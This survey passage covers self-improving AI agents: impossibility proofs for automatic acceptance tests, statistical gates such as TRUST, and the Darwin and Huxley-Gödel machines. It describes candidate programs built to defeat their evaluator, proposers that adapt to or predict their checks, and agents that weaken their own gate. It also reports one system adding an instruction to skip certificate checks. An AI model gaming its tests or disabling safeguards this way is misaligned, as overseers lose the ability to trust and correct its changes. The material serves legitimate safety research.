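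The obstacle therefore matters most for rewrites, such as a faster proof search, whose benefits depend on later proofs. Schmidhuber's single proof would have to show that those later proofs lead to good rewrites, and the machine has no short, general way to prove this.

A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a call for work on tiling agents, suggests assuming a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes very powerful. If the proof checker belongs to this part, the agent never has to approve a new one, but its designers have to establish that the original can be trusted. Fixing the checker would also limit the agent's freedom to rewrite everything, which is what distinguishes a Gödel machine from AIXItl.

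## Why no automatic test can accept exactly the real improvements

A proof checker is one kind of acceptance test, an automatic procedure that decides whether to adopt a proposed change to an agent. Many acceptance tests don't require proofs. A coding agent may keep a change to its own code because the new version passes a set of tests, or because a second model approves it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues prove that if the agents can be arbitrary programs, no acceptance test can accept every change that makes the agent better and reject all the others.

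### Agents, scores and tests

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program with a true score, J. In their simplest case, J(p) is 1 if program p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, including when p runs forever. A program q is a real improvement over p if J(q) > J(p). No program can compute this score, because computing it would solve the halting problem.

An acceptance test V receives the old program p and the new program q, and it must always halt and either accept or reject q. The test is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The theorem is that no test is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

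### A program that defeats its test

The proof uses a program that runs the test on its own text. Such programs exist by Kleene's recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. It states that for any computable transformation f that turns every program into a program, some program n behaves exactly like f(n), although the two texts may differ. For example, if f turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, then n prints its own text.

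The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* is short. In terms of programs, it goes as follows:

1. For any program x, let b(x) be the program that runs x with x's own text as input, treats the output as a program and runs that. One can always write b(x) down, even if running it would never end.
2. Let k be a program that turns any x into f(b(x)).
3. Let n be b(k). When n runs, it first runs k on k's text. The output is f(b(k)), which is f(n), and n then runs it. So n behaves like f(n).

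Suppose V is a sound and complete test, and let the old agent p be a program that outputs 0. For any program e, let f(e) be the program that runs V on p and e, then outputs 0 if V accepts e and 1 if V rejects it. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program q behaves like f(q). Because V always halts, it either accepts or rejects q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so V is incomplete.

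Adding a special rule for q to the test doesn't help, because the amended test is a new program, and the same construction produces another candidate on which it fails.

The argument covers any score that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some possible behaviour scores higher than another. Expected reward over a fixed horizon and the success rate on a benchmark qualify. The argument doesn't directly cover the utility function of a Gödel machine, because that function also depends on computing time. A candidate that runs the test on itself uses time, and might therefore lose the advantage it was supposed to have.

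### Rice's theorem

For a fixed old agent, the impossibility also follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some but not all programs have it, then no program can decide in every case whether a given program has that property.

Suppose, for example, that a test could always tell whether a program adds two numbers correctly. To find out whether a program h halts, one could write a program that runs h and then adds its two inputs. This program adds correctly exactly when h halts, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Whether a program scores higher than p also depends only on its behaviour, so no test can decide that either.

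Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues had used Rice's theorem to show that any evaluator that always halts is unsound or incomplete when it judges whether new versions of a program reach a given level of performance.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) already named Rice's theorem as an obstacle to searching through arbitrary programs, but argued that programs designed for a specific goal avoid it. This may be true of programs designed to be easy to check. But the candidate q is also designed for a specific goal, defeating the test, so having such a goal is not enough to avoid the obstacle.

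Moser and colleagues' proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits its evaluator, and the same construction works for a seemingly easier task.

### Searching, chance and secrecy

A program could instead search a list of proposals for one real improvement. This searcher receives the old agent and the code that generates the list. It must return a real improvement if the list contains one, and it must never return anything else. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this task, because the searcher can read the generating code and doesn't have to classify every proposal.

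Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher can do this for all generators. They construct a generator whose first proposal, q, runs the searcher on that same generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the old agent, which scores 0. If the searcher picks q, it has therefore returned a program that is no improvement. If it picks anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

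Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 for every pair of programs. If it flips ten coins, another program can run it on all 1,024 possible sequences of flips and accept if at least half lead to acceptance. This second program would be a test that uses no randomness and never errs, which the first theorem rules out. The argument requires a low error rate for every pair, so it doesn't rule out a test that is rarely wrong across the proposals an agent usually makes.

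Keeping the test secret can stop a proposer from constructing q, but q still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the test from its decisions or from a reviewer's comments. If the test has memory, then for each state it can reach, there is a candidate that defeats it. Dividing the work among a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator makes little difference, because together they form a single program. The argument fails for proposals that cannot depend on the test in any way. It also doesn't apply if a human makes the decision, since it covers only tests that are programs.

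### What a proof requirement misses

A test like a Gödel machine's accepts q only if q comes with a proof, in a fixed sound formal system, that J(q) > J(p). Such a test always halts and accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show it must miss infinitely many of them.

No automatic test can accept exactly the real improvements because a program can list all the provable improvements but not all the real ones. It lists the provable ones by going through every possible proof and recording each pair of programs for which a proof shows that one improves on the other.

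Suppose a program could list all the real improvements. Any program that scores 0 would eventually appear on the list as an old agent, because a program that outputs 1 is better. If a program scores 1, running it eventually reveals this. We could therefore compute any program's score by running it while watching the list. Since no program can compute the score, no program can list all the real improvements. A program can list the provable improvements, so these must leave out some real ones. They must leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, we could add them to the program's list and complete it.

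Suppose p searches for a contradiction in the test's own formal system and outputs 1 if it finds one, while q outputs 1 immediately. The system is sound, so p searches forever and scores 0, and q is a real improvement. As with Leike's Gödel prior, the system can't prove that q is better, because it would then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

In this example, the difficulty comes from the old agent's score. If the old agent halts and outputs 0, every real improvement has a proof, because one can turn the record of the new agent's run, which ends with the output 1, into a proof. Under other scoring rules, the difficulty can come from the new agent's score. For example, if an agent scores 1 only when it never crashes, no finite run can establish that score.

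A designer may choose a sound test even though it misses some improvements. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) similarly contrasts statistical classifiers with sound tests that accept only some of the safe changes.

### A guarantee within fixed limits

A test can be both sound and complete for a score with a time limit. Let a program's timed score be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues describe a searcher that also limits the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. It runs the old agent and then each proposal for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal with a higher timed score than the old agent.

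This searcher always halts, and it returns only programs that improve the timed score. If all the proposals within the limit arrive on time and at least one improves the score, it finds an improvement. With T = 1,000,000, 100 proposals and 10,000 steps to generate each, it takes at most about 102 million steps, not counting the overhead of simulating the programs.

The earlier construction no longer works. A candidate that ran this searcher on itself would need more than T steps, because the searcher runs each candidate for up to T steps. The candidate would run out of time and score 0. The limits may vary with the old agent and the generator, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts.

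For an agent that interacts with an environment, a finite horizon alone is not enough. Moser and colleagues add several assumptions:

- There are finitely many actions and observations.
- Programs can compute the environment's probabilities and rewards, and these are all fractions.
- The agent has a limited number of steps to choose each action, and takes a default action if it runs out of time.

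The expected reward is then a finite sum that a program can calculate exactly. Fractions matter because a program can always determine whether two of them are equal and, if not, which is larger. If the probabilities or rewards are other computable numbers, a program can approximate the scores but may never determine whether two are equal, as with ties in AIXI's values. We can still design a test that accepts only changes whose estimated advantage exceeds a known margin.

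One of these assumptions is that the environment is known. If the designer's model of the environment is wrong, the test is still sound and complete for the score in the model, but that score may differ from what the agent would earn in the real environment.

### Five accepted updates that make an agent worse

Even in a known environment, a timed score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of programs. Suppose there are ten tasks. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually answers correctly, while the timed score counts only those it answers correctly within T steps.

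The first program, p₀, answers every task correctly but takes more than T steps on each. Each update makes one of these slow answers fast and makes another wrong.

| Program | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
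| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test that is sound and complete for the timed score accepts all five updates, although each one lowers the true score. None of the programs runs the test on itself or uses deception to pass. The test misses the losses because the timed score doesn't count correct answers that arrive after the time limit.

A longer time limit would reveal the problem, since p₀ would then score 10 and p₁ only 9. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for each update and occasionally rechecking the agent with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

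The damage in this example is limited. Any answer that is correct within T steps is also correct without a time limit, so the true score is never lower than the timed score. After p₅, the next update the test accepts must have a timed score of at least 6, and therefore a true score of at least 6. This limit doesn't hold for a benchmark that marks some wrong answers as correct, because the true score can then be lower than the benchmark score.

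### How common the bad cases are

The impossibility theorems show that every test fails for some pair of programs and that every searcher fails for some generator, but not how often this happens. Moser and colleagues say that self-improvement remains possible and that useful tests may exist for restricted settings. Their contribution is to apply diagonal arguments and Kleene's theorem to acceptance tests and to separate the impossible guarantees from the achievable ones. Both techniques are classical, and they don't claim any new ones. They formalised the first two theorems and the positive result for bounded searches in Lean.

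An undecidable problem can be easy in almost all cases. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, by Hamkins and Miasnikov, shows this for Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. In a large random program, the machine's head at first moves much like a random walk, and it almost always runs off the left end before the program repeats a state. The computation then stops without officially halting. A simple algorithm can detect this, so the share of programs it classifies correctly approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

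We can conclude little from this about useful programs, because nearly all the easy cases are trivial. The argument also fails if the tape is endless in both directions, although we can still classify about 13.5 per cent of large programs immediately because they contain no instruction to halt. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) reports that halting becomes undecidable again under a stricter definition of "almost all", which requires the share of hard cases to shrink exponentially.

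Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, stress that such percentages depend on the programming language, since it is easy to imagine a language in which most programs halt for trivial reasons. For the machines used to define Kolmogorov complexity, they prove that the fraction of programs up to a given length that halt does not approach a limit as the length grows.

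The changes a real agent proposes are not a random sample of all programs. An agent that edits working code will mostly produce programs that run, and an agent that has learned what its test rewards may produce unusually many programs that exploit the test. To find out how often a test errs on such proposals, someone has to measure its errors on them.

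## Self-improvement on statistical evidence instead of proof

No acceptance test can be right about every program, but its designers can limit how often it errs on the changes an agent proposes. They usually run the old and new versions of the agent on a sample of tasks and compare their scores. Such a test supports the claim that the new version scores higher on average on tasks like those in the sample, which is much narrower than the Gödel machine's target theorem.

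### One error allowance for all changes

A test at the 5 per cent level accepts a useless change at most one time in twenty. This may be good enough for a single change, but a self-improving agent tests many. If it tests 20 useless changes independently, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 per cent. An accepted change also becomes part of the system that later changes build on, so one error can do lasting damage.

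The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues divides a single error allowance among all the decisions it will ever make. If the allowance is 0.05 and the shares keep halving, the first change tested gets 0.025, the second 0.0125, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 0.05, so the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5 per cent, however many changes the agent tests.

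A smaller share requires more evidence. The simplest test in the paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from its true value. If each comparison gives a score difference between −1 and 1, the machine accepts a change after n comparisons when the average gain exceeds

2 · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where δ is the share for this decision. For an average gain of 0.1, the first change needs about 740 comparisons and the third about 1,015. With halving, the hundredth change would need about 14,500. A later revision of the paper gives the k-th decision a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which also adds up to 0.05. The third change then needs slightly more evidence, about 1,100 comparisons, but the hundredth needs only about 2,400.

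### How the Statistical Gödel Machine confirms a change

Wu and colleagues separate the program that proposes changes from the gate that accepts them. The proposer can be anything, even a random generator. The machine first screens each proposal on a few runs, then tests the promising ones on fresh runs, because a proposal that passed screening by luck would still look good on the screening runs. In one variant, only the tests on fresh runs use up the allowance, so proposals that fail screening don't reduce it.

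A confirmation can stop early if it works like a series of bets. The machine starts with a fortune of 1 and, before each comparison, bets part of it on the new version. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The fortune has to reach 160 to confirm the third change in the halving example.

Suppose each comparison is a win or a loss and the machine always bets a fifth of its fortune. A win multiplies the fortune by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the new version wins 62.5 per cent of comparisons, the fortune typically grows by 3 per cent each time and reaches 160 after about 170 comparisons. If it wins 55 per cent, the fortune tends to shrink slightly, and the machine may never accept the change even though the new version is better.

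The original algorithm carried the fortune over from one proposal to the next, which breaks the guarantee. If a real improvement had raised the fortune to 1,000, a harmful proposal tested afterwards would start far above the threshold and pass. In the revised experiments, the fortune is reset to 1 for each confirmation.

### What its experiments found

The 2025 experiments mostly changed the training settings of small models. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the gate accepted one of ten proposals, which raised accuracy from 56.05 to 61.56 per cent across 30 pairs of training runs. On ImageNet-100, a proposal scored 2.9 percentage points better in screening but 4 points worse in confirmation, so the gate rejected it.

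The ImageNet case shows why confirmation needs fresh runs. The CIFAR-100 certificate is less convincing. Differences in accuracy can range from −100 to 100 points. With that range, Hoeffding's inequality requires an average gain of over 39 points from 30 pairs, even if this one decision gets the whole allowance of 0.1. The reported certificate must therefore assume a much narrower range. The revision also no longer counts an earlier gain on CIFAR-10, a simpler image set, as certified.

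The revision relies more on simulations, in which the true effect of every change is known. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated agents for 40 rounds in each of several settings and compared their gate with one that tests every change at the 5 per cent level. When the best changes were large (a gain of 0.25), 0.15 per cent of agents using their gate accepted at least one useless or harmful change, compared with 3.95 per cent using the other gate. Their gate required about 20 per cent more comparisons, and final utility was slightly lower, at 1.25 instead of 1.30. When the best changes were small (a gain of 0.1), final utility was 0.031 with their gate and 0.121 with the other.

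In these simulations, the shared allowance made the machine give up three quarters of the possible gains from small improvements, and nearly all the errors the allowance prevented were changes with no effect. Confirmation itself was much more valuable in another test, with a program that calculates integrals. At one accuracy setting, accepting changes after screening alone led to a harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs, while both gates with confirmation made no errors.

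Later improvements become very hard to confirm if the number of comparisons has a fixed limit. With at most 512 comparisons and a true gain of 0.1, the first confirmation succeeds with probability 23.6 per cent, the tenth with 4.6 per cent and the fortieth with 1 per cent. Even the best possible test would reach only 4 per cent at the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that under such a limit, in their win-or-lose model, with probability 1 the machine will accept only finitely many changes. The theorem doesn't establish when the machine will stop accepting changes, and doesn't cover machines that test later changes for longer.

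### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is that there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every accepted version scores higher on average than the version it replaced. It assumes that comparisons are independent, have a known range and come from an unchanging source, and that the procedure for measuring scores stays the same. If the machine draws its tasks at random from a fixed pool, the guarantee applies to the average over that pool and not to tasks outside it.

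A Gödel machine would also have to prove that adopting the new version is better than continuing to search, taking into account the time spent on testing and the effect on later rewrites. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations measure only whether each change is an improvement when the machine accepts it.

Reactive environments that never restart cause a further difficulty, because the agent has only one history and no sample of tasks shows what would have happened if it had kept its old policy. In LunarLander, a simulated landing game that Wu and colleagues also used, the agent's actions affect everything that follows, but only until the craft lands or crashes. The game then restarts, so the agent can compare many complete games.

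### Limiting the share of bad updates

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the proportion of accepted updates that are bad, rather than trying to prevent even one false acceptance. It is for agents that keep the same language model but change the prompts, memory, tools and workflow around it. An update is bad if it lowers the agent's true average score by at least a chosen tolerance. In the experiments, the tolerance is 10 percentage points, and the theorem guarantees that the expected share of bad updates among those accepted is at most 30 per cent.

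Each round works as follows:

1. A proposer suggests an update, using the results of earlier rounds.
2. A language model judges how promising the update is, and TRUST uses this judgement to decide how much of the remaining allowance to spend on it.
3. TRUST compares the old and new versions on tasks from a fixed pool and bets as before, but against the hypothesis that the update loses 10 points or more.
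4. It accepts the update if the fortune reaches the threshold, and otherwise keeps the old version.

The language model can waste the allowance by misjudging an update, but it can't break the guarantee, because TRUST fixes the threshold before the test.

In TRUST, each accepted update makes later ones easier to accept. If an allowance of 0.30 is spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round gets 0.01, and TRUST multiplies this by one plus the number of updates already accepted to set the test level. The first update needs a fortune of 100, but after four acceptances the level is 0.05 and the next update needs only 20. TRUST can relax its threshold because one bad update is a smaller share of five accepted updates than of one. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead requires more evidence for later changes.

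A proposer that sees earlier results may tune its updates to the task pool, so the proof has to assume a limit on how much better an update can look on reused tasks than it really is. With the settings used, it assumes that an update that really loses at least 10 points still appears to lose at least 8 on average on those tasks. Gao and colleagues have no method for checking from data whether this 2-point allowance is large enough.

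The tests of TRUST used two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and one programming benchmark, APPS. Each benchmark was run with two language models for 30 rounds, repeated five times. The greedy gate in the table accepts any update with a higher validation score. PACE, by Zayx Shawn, limits errors only within each round. The figures are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model, measured on separate test tasks.

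| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Largest loss along the way (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The Hoeffding version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three updates across all its runs, and a version with a different test accepted none. TRUST's advantage over the greedy gate in final gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in stability is much clearer. TRUST accepted only 11 to 21 per cent of the improvements its proposer found, depending on the benchmark and model.

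TRUST has an advantage over the Statistical Gödel Machine partly because its test is easier to pass. An update with a true gain of 5 points is 5 points above the Statistical Gödel Machine's boundary of 0, but 15 points above TRUST's boundary of −10. The number of comparisons needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of this distance, so TRUST needs about a ninth as many for this update.

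The tolerance also weakens the guarantee. Five updates that each lose 9 points would lower the score by 45 points without any of them counting as unacceptable. Similar drift can occur when a test misses part of the true score. Such updates should seldom pass, because they are close to the boundary, but the 30 per cent bound doesn't rule them out. The bound also doesn't certify any particular update, whereas a Gödel machine needs a separate proof for every rewrite.

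### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

An agent can improve its score on the data it has while losing any guarantee that it will learn from more data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that learn to label examples and can rewrite how they learn. These agents accept a change when they can prove that it immediately raises their utility on the available evidence.

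Such an agent chooses a labelling rule from a class of rules. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class as the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d has VC dimension d + 1. Wang and colleagues call a class learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, a fixed number of independent examples is enough, whatever distribution the examples come from. By a classical theorem, a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

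Wang and colleagues apply this theorem to all the rules an agent could reach by rewriting itself. Learnability is preserved if and only if these rules, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A version that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move through infinitely many such versions might reach every possible rule.

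An agent can lose learnability if its utility function never falls when the fit to the data improves and gives a bonus for a higher VC dimension, and if the agent can always find a more flexible class of rules that fits the data at least as well. If the rules are polynomials, it can raise the degree by one, since the new class still contains all the old rules. The agent proves that the change raises its utility, accepts it and can do the same again without end. With 100 different numbers labelled by coin flips, a polynomial of degree 99 can match every label, yet it predicts new labels no better than chance.

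This proof depends mainly on the bonus. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent without one can also lose learnability if nothing limits its flexibility, but this doesn't show that it will. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well in practice, as large neural networks often do where these worst-case bounds guarantee nothing.

The example shows that requiring proof protects an agent only if the agent has to prove the right statement. The proofs in the example are about immediate utility on data already seen. A Gödel machine's target theorem is about expected utility over the rest of the machine's life, so a sound Gödel machine could not prove it for a change that lowered this utility by ruining later predictions.

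Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard called Two-Gate, which has two conditions. The new class must lie within a fixed family of limited VC dimension, and the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. With high probability, the validation error of every rule in the family is within ε of its true error, and τ is the improvement the designers want. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.01, the validation error must fall by at least 0.07. Then, even if validation understates the new rule's error by 0.03 and overstates the old rule's by 0.03, the true error still falls by at least 0.01.

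Because this bound covers every rule in the family at once, the agent can reuse its validation data for any number of changes without dividing the allowed chance of failure among them. But the data set must be large. For a VC dimension of 100, a 5 per cent chance of failure and ε = 0.03, the formula gives about 114,000 examples, ignoring an unspecified constant. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, there can be at most 20 changes that each lower it by 0.01.

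The safeguard establishes that each accepted change lowers the error on examples from one fixed distribution. It doesn't cover an agent whose actions change the examples it will later see, an effect that a Gödel machine would have to take into account. The safeguard also works only if the agent can't weaken the two conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem of how to protect whatever protects the gate.

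### The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines

Other systems measure performance without bounding the probability of error. An early example was *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which let a language model read and rewrite its own running code, including the code that handles rewrites. With GPT-3.5, it scored 64.2 per cent on a multilingual test of school mathematics, against 53.4 per cent for an earlier automated method. The paper reports scores for the final agents on four benchmarks, and the system required no certificate for individual changes.

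The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents instead of always building on the best one. It repeatedly picks a parent from the archive, changes the parent's code and tests the resulting child. The probability of picking a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has nine children is about as likely to be picked as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. A weak agent can therefore have successful descendants. The procedures for keeping the archive and choosing parents stay fixed, so, unlike a Gödel machine, the system can't rewrite all of its own code.

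Its main benchmark was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The best agent's score rose from about 20 per cent to 50 per cent. In a run where the initial agent made all the changes, the best score was 39 per cent, and without the archive it was 23 per cent. Testing was staged, from 10 tasks to 60 and, for the strongest agents, 200. With 200 tasks, a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone can't explain the rise. But picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the best agent's ability. The result also doesn't show that any particular change helped, or that the gain extends to other kinds of work.

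The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, changes how the search chooses parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the machine's central measure, clade-level metaproductivity, which combines the performance of an agent and all its descendants, together called a clade. Suppose agent A scores 40 per cent and its descendants do no better, while agent B scores 35 per cent but its descendants reach 50. B is the better parent by this measure, even though A's own score is higher.

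This is closer to the target theorem, which also counts the effects of later rewrites. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet. A Gödel machine would need a proof about those descendants, while a real system has to estimate the value from the ones it has already produced and tested.

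*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit its procedure for making changes. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a flawed benchmark corrupted such a system. Some tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. The system added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A score that counts only completed tasks doesn't measure this loss of security.

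### Whether feedback directs the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine usually bases a change on one of the parent agent's failures. A reasoning model reads the record of the failed task and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent carries it out. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the system's public logs to test whether a change repairs the failure that prompted it more often than the parent's other failures. Because the system picked the prompting failures at random, any systematic difference would be an effect of the feedback.

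The logs showed no such effect. Of 145 changes, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, while 16.4 would be expected if the feedback made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3 per cent for these failures and 11.6 per cent for the others, and chance could explain the gap. The test had an 89 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

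The changes may still have been useful. They were meant to be general improvements, and a change that helps equally with all failures would show no special effect on one of them. But in the main SWE-bench run, a typical change fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

The scores could still rise because the system selects among the results. In Rong He's simulations, changes had no effect on average, but their effects varied as much as those of the real changes, and good agents were more likely to become parents. The median best score was 51 per cent in the simulations, compared with 50 in the real run. Without the archive, the figures were 24 and 23 per cent. Selection among undirected changes is therefore enough to explain the gains, though other mechanisms may also have contributed.

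The logs also contain little evidence that better agents make better changes. The average improvement per change didn't grow with the parent's score. But agents that edited themselves produced working successors in 49 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 33 per cent when the initial agent did all the editing. The higher rate gave the selection process more candidates, but it doesn't show that each candidate was better.

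Feedback had a clearer effect in controlled experiments with small language models that revised their own written instructions. In the first study, the model saw a question it had failed, together with the correct answer. Of 27 revisions to sound instructions, 14 led the model to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score over all 180 questions fell by 19 points, often because the revision removed a rule about the length or format of answers. When the researcher planted faulty rules in the instructions, revisions raised the average score by 5.4 points.

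A second study protected the format rules and tested the revisions on questions not used in the editing. One model repaired a failed question 20 percentage points more often when it saw that question than when it saw another failure from the same category. For the other model, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. Gains on new questions came almost entirely from instructions with a planted fault, where removing one cause repaired many failures. Instructions without a planted fault did not improve on average, even after eight rounds of revision.
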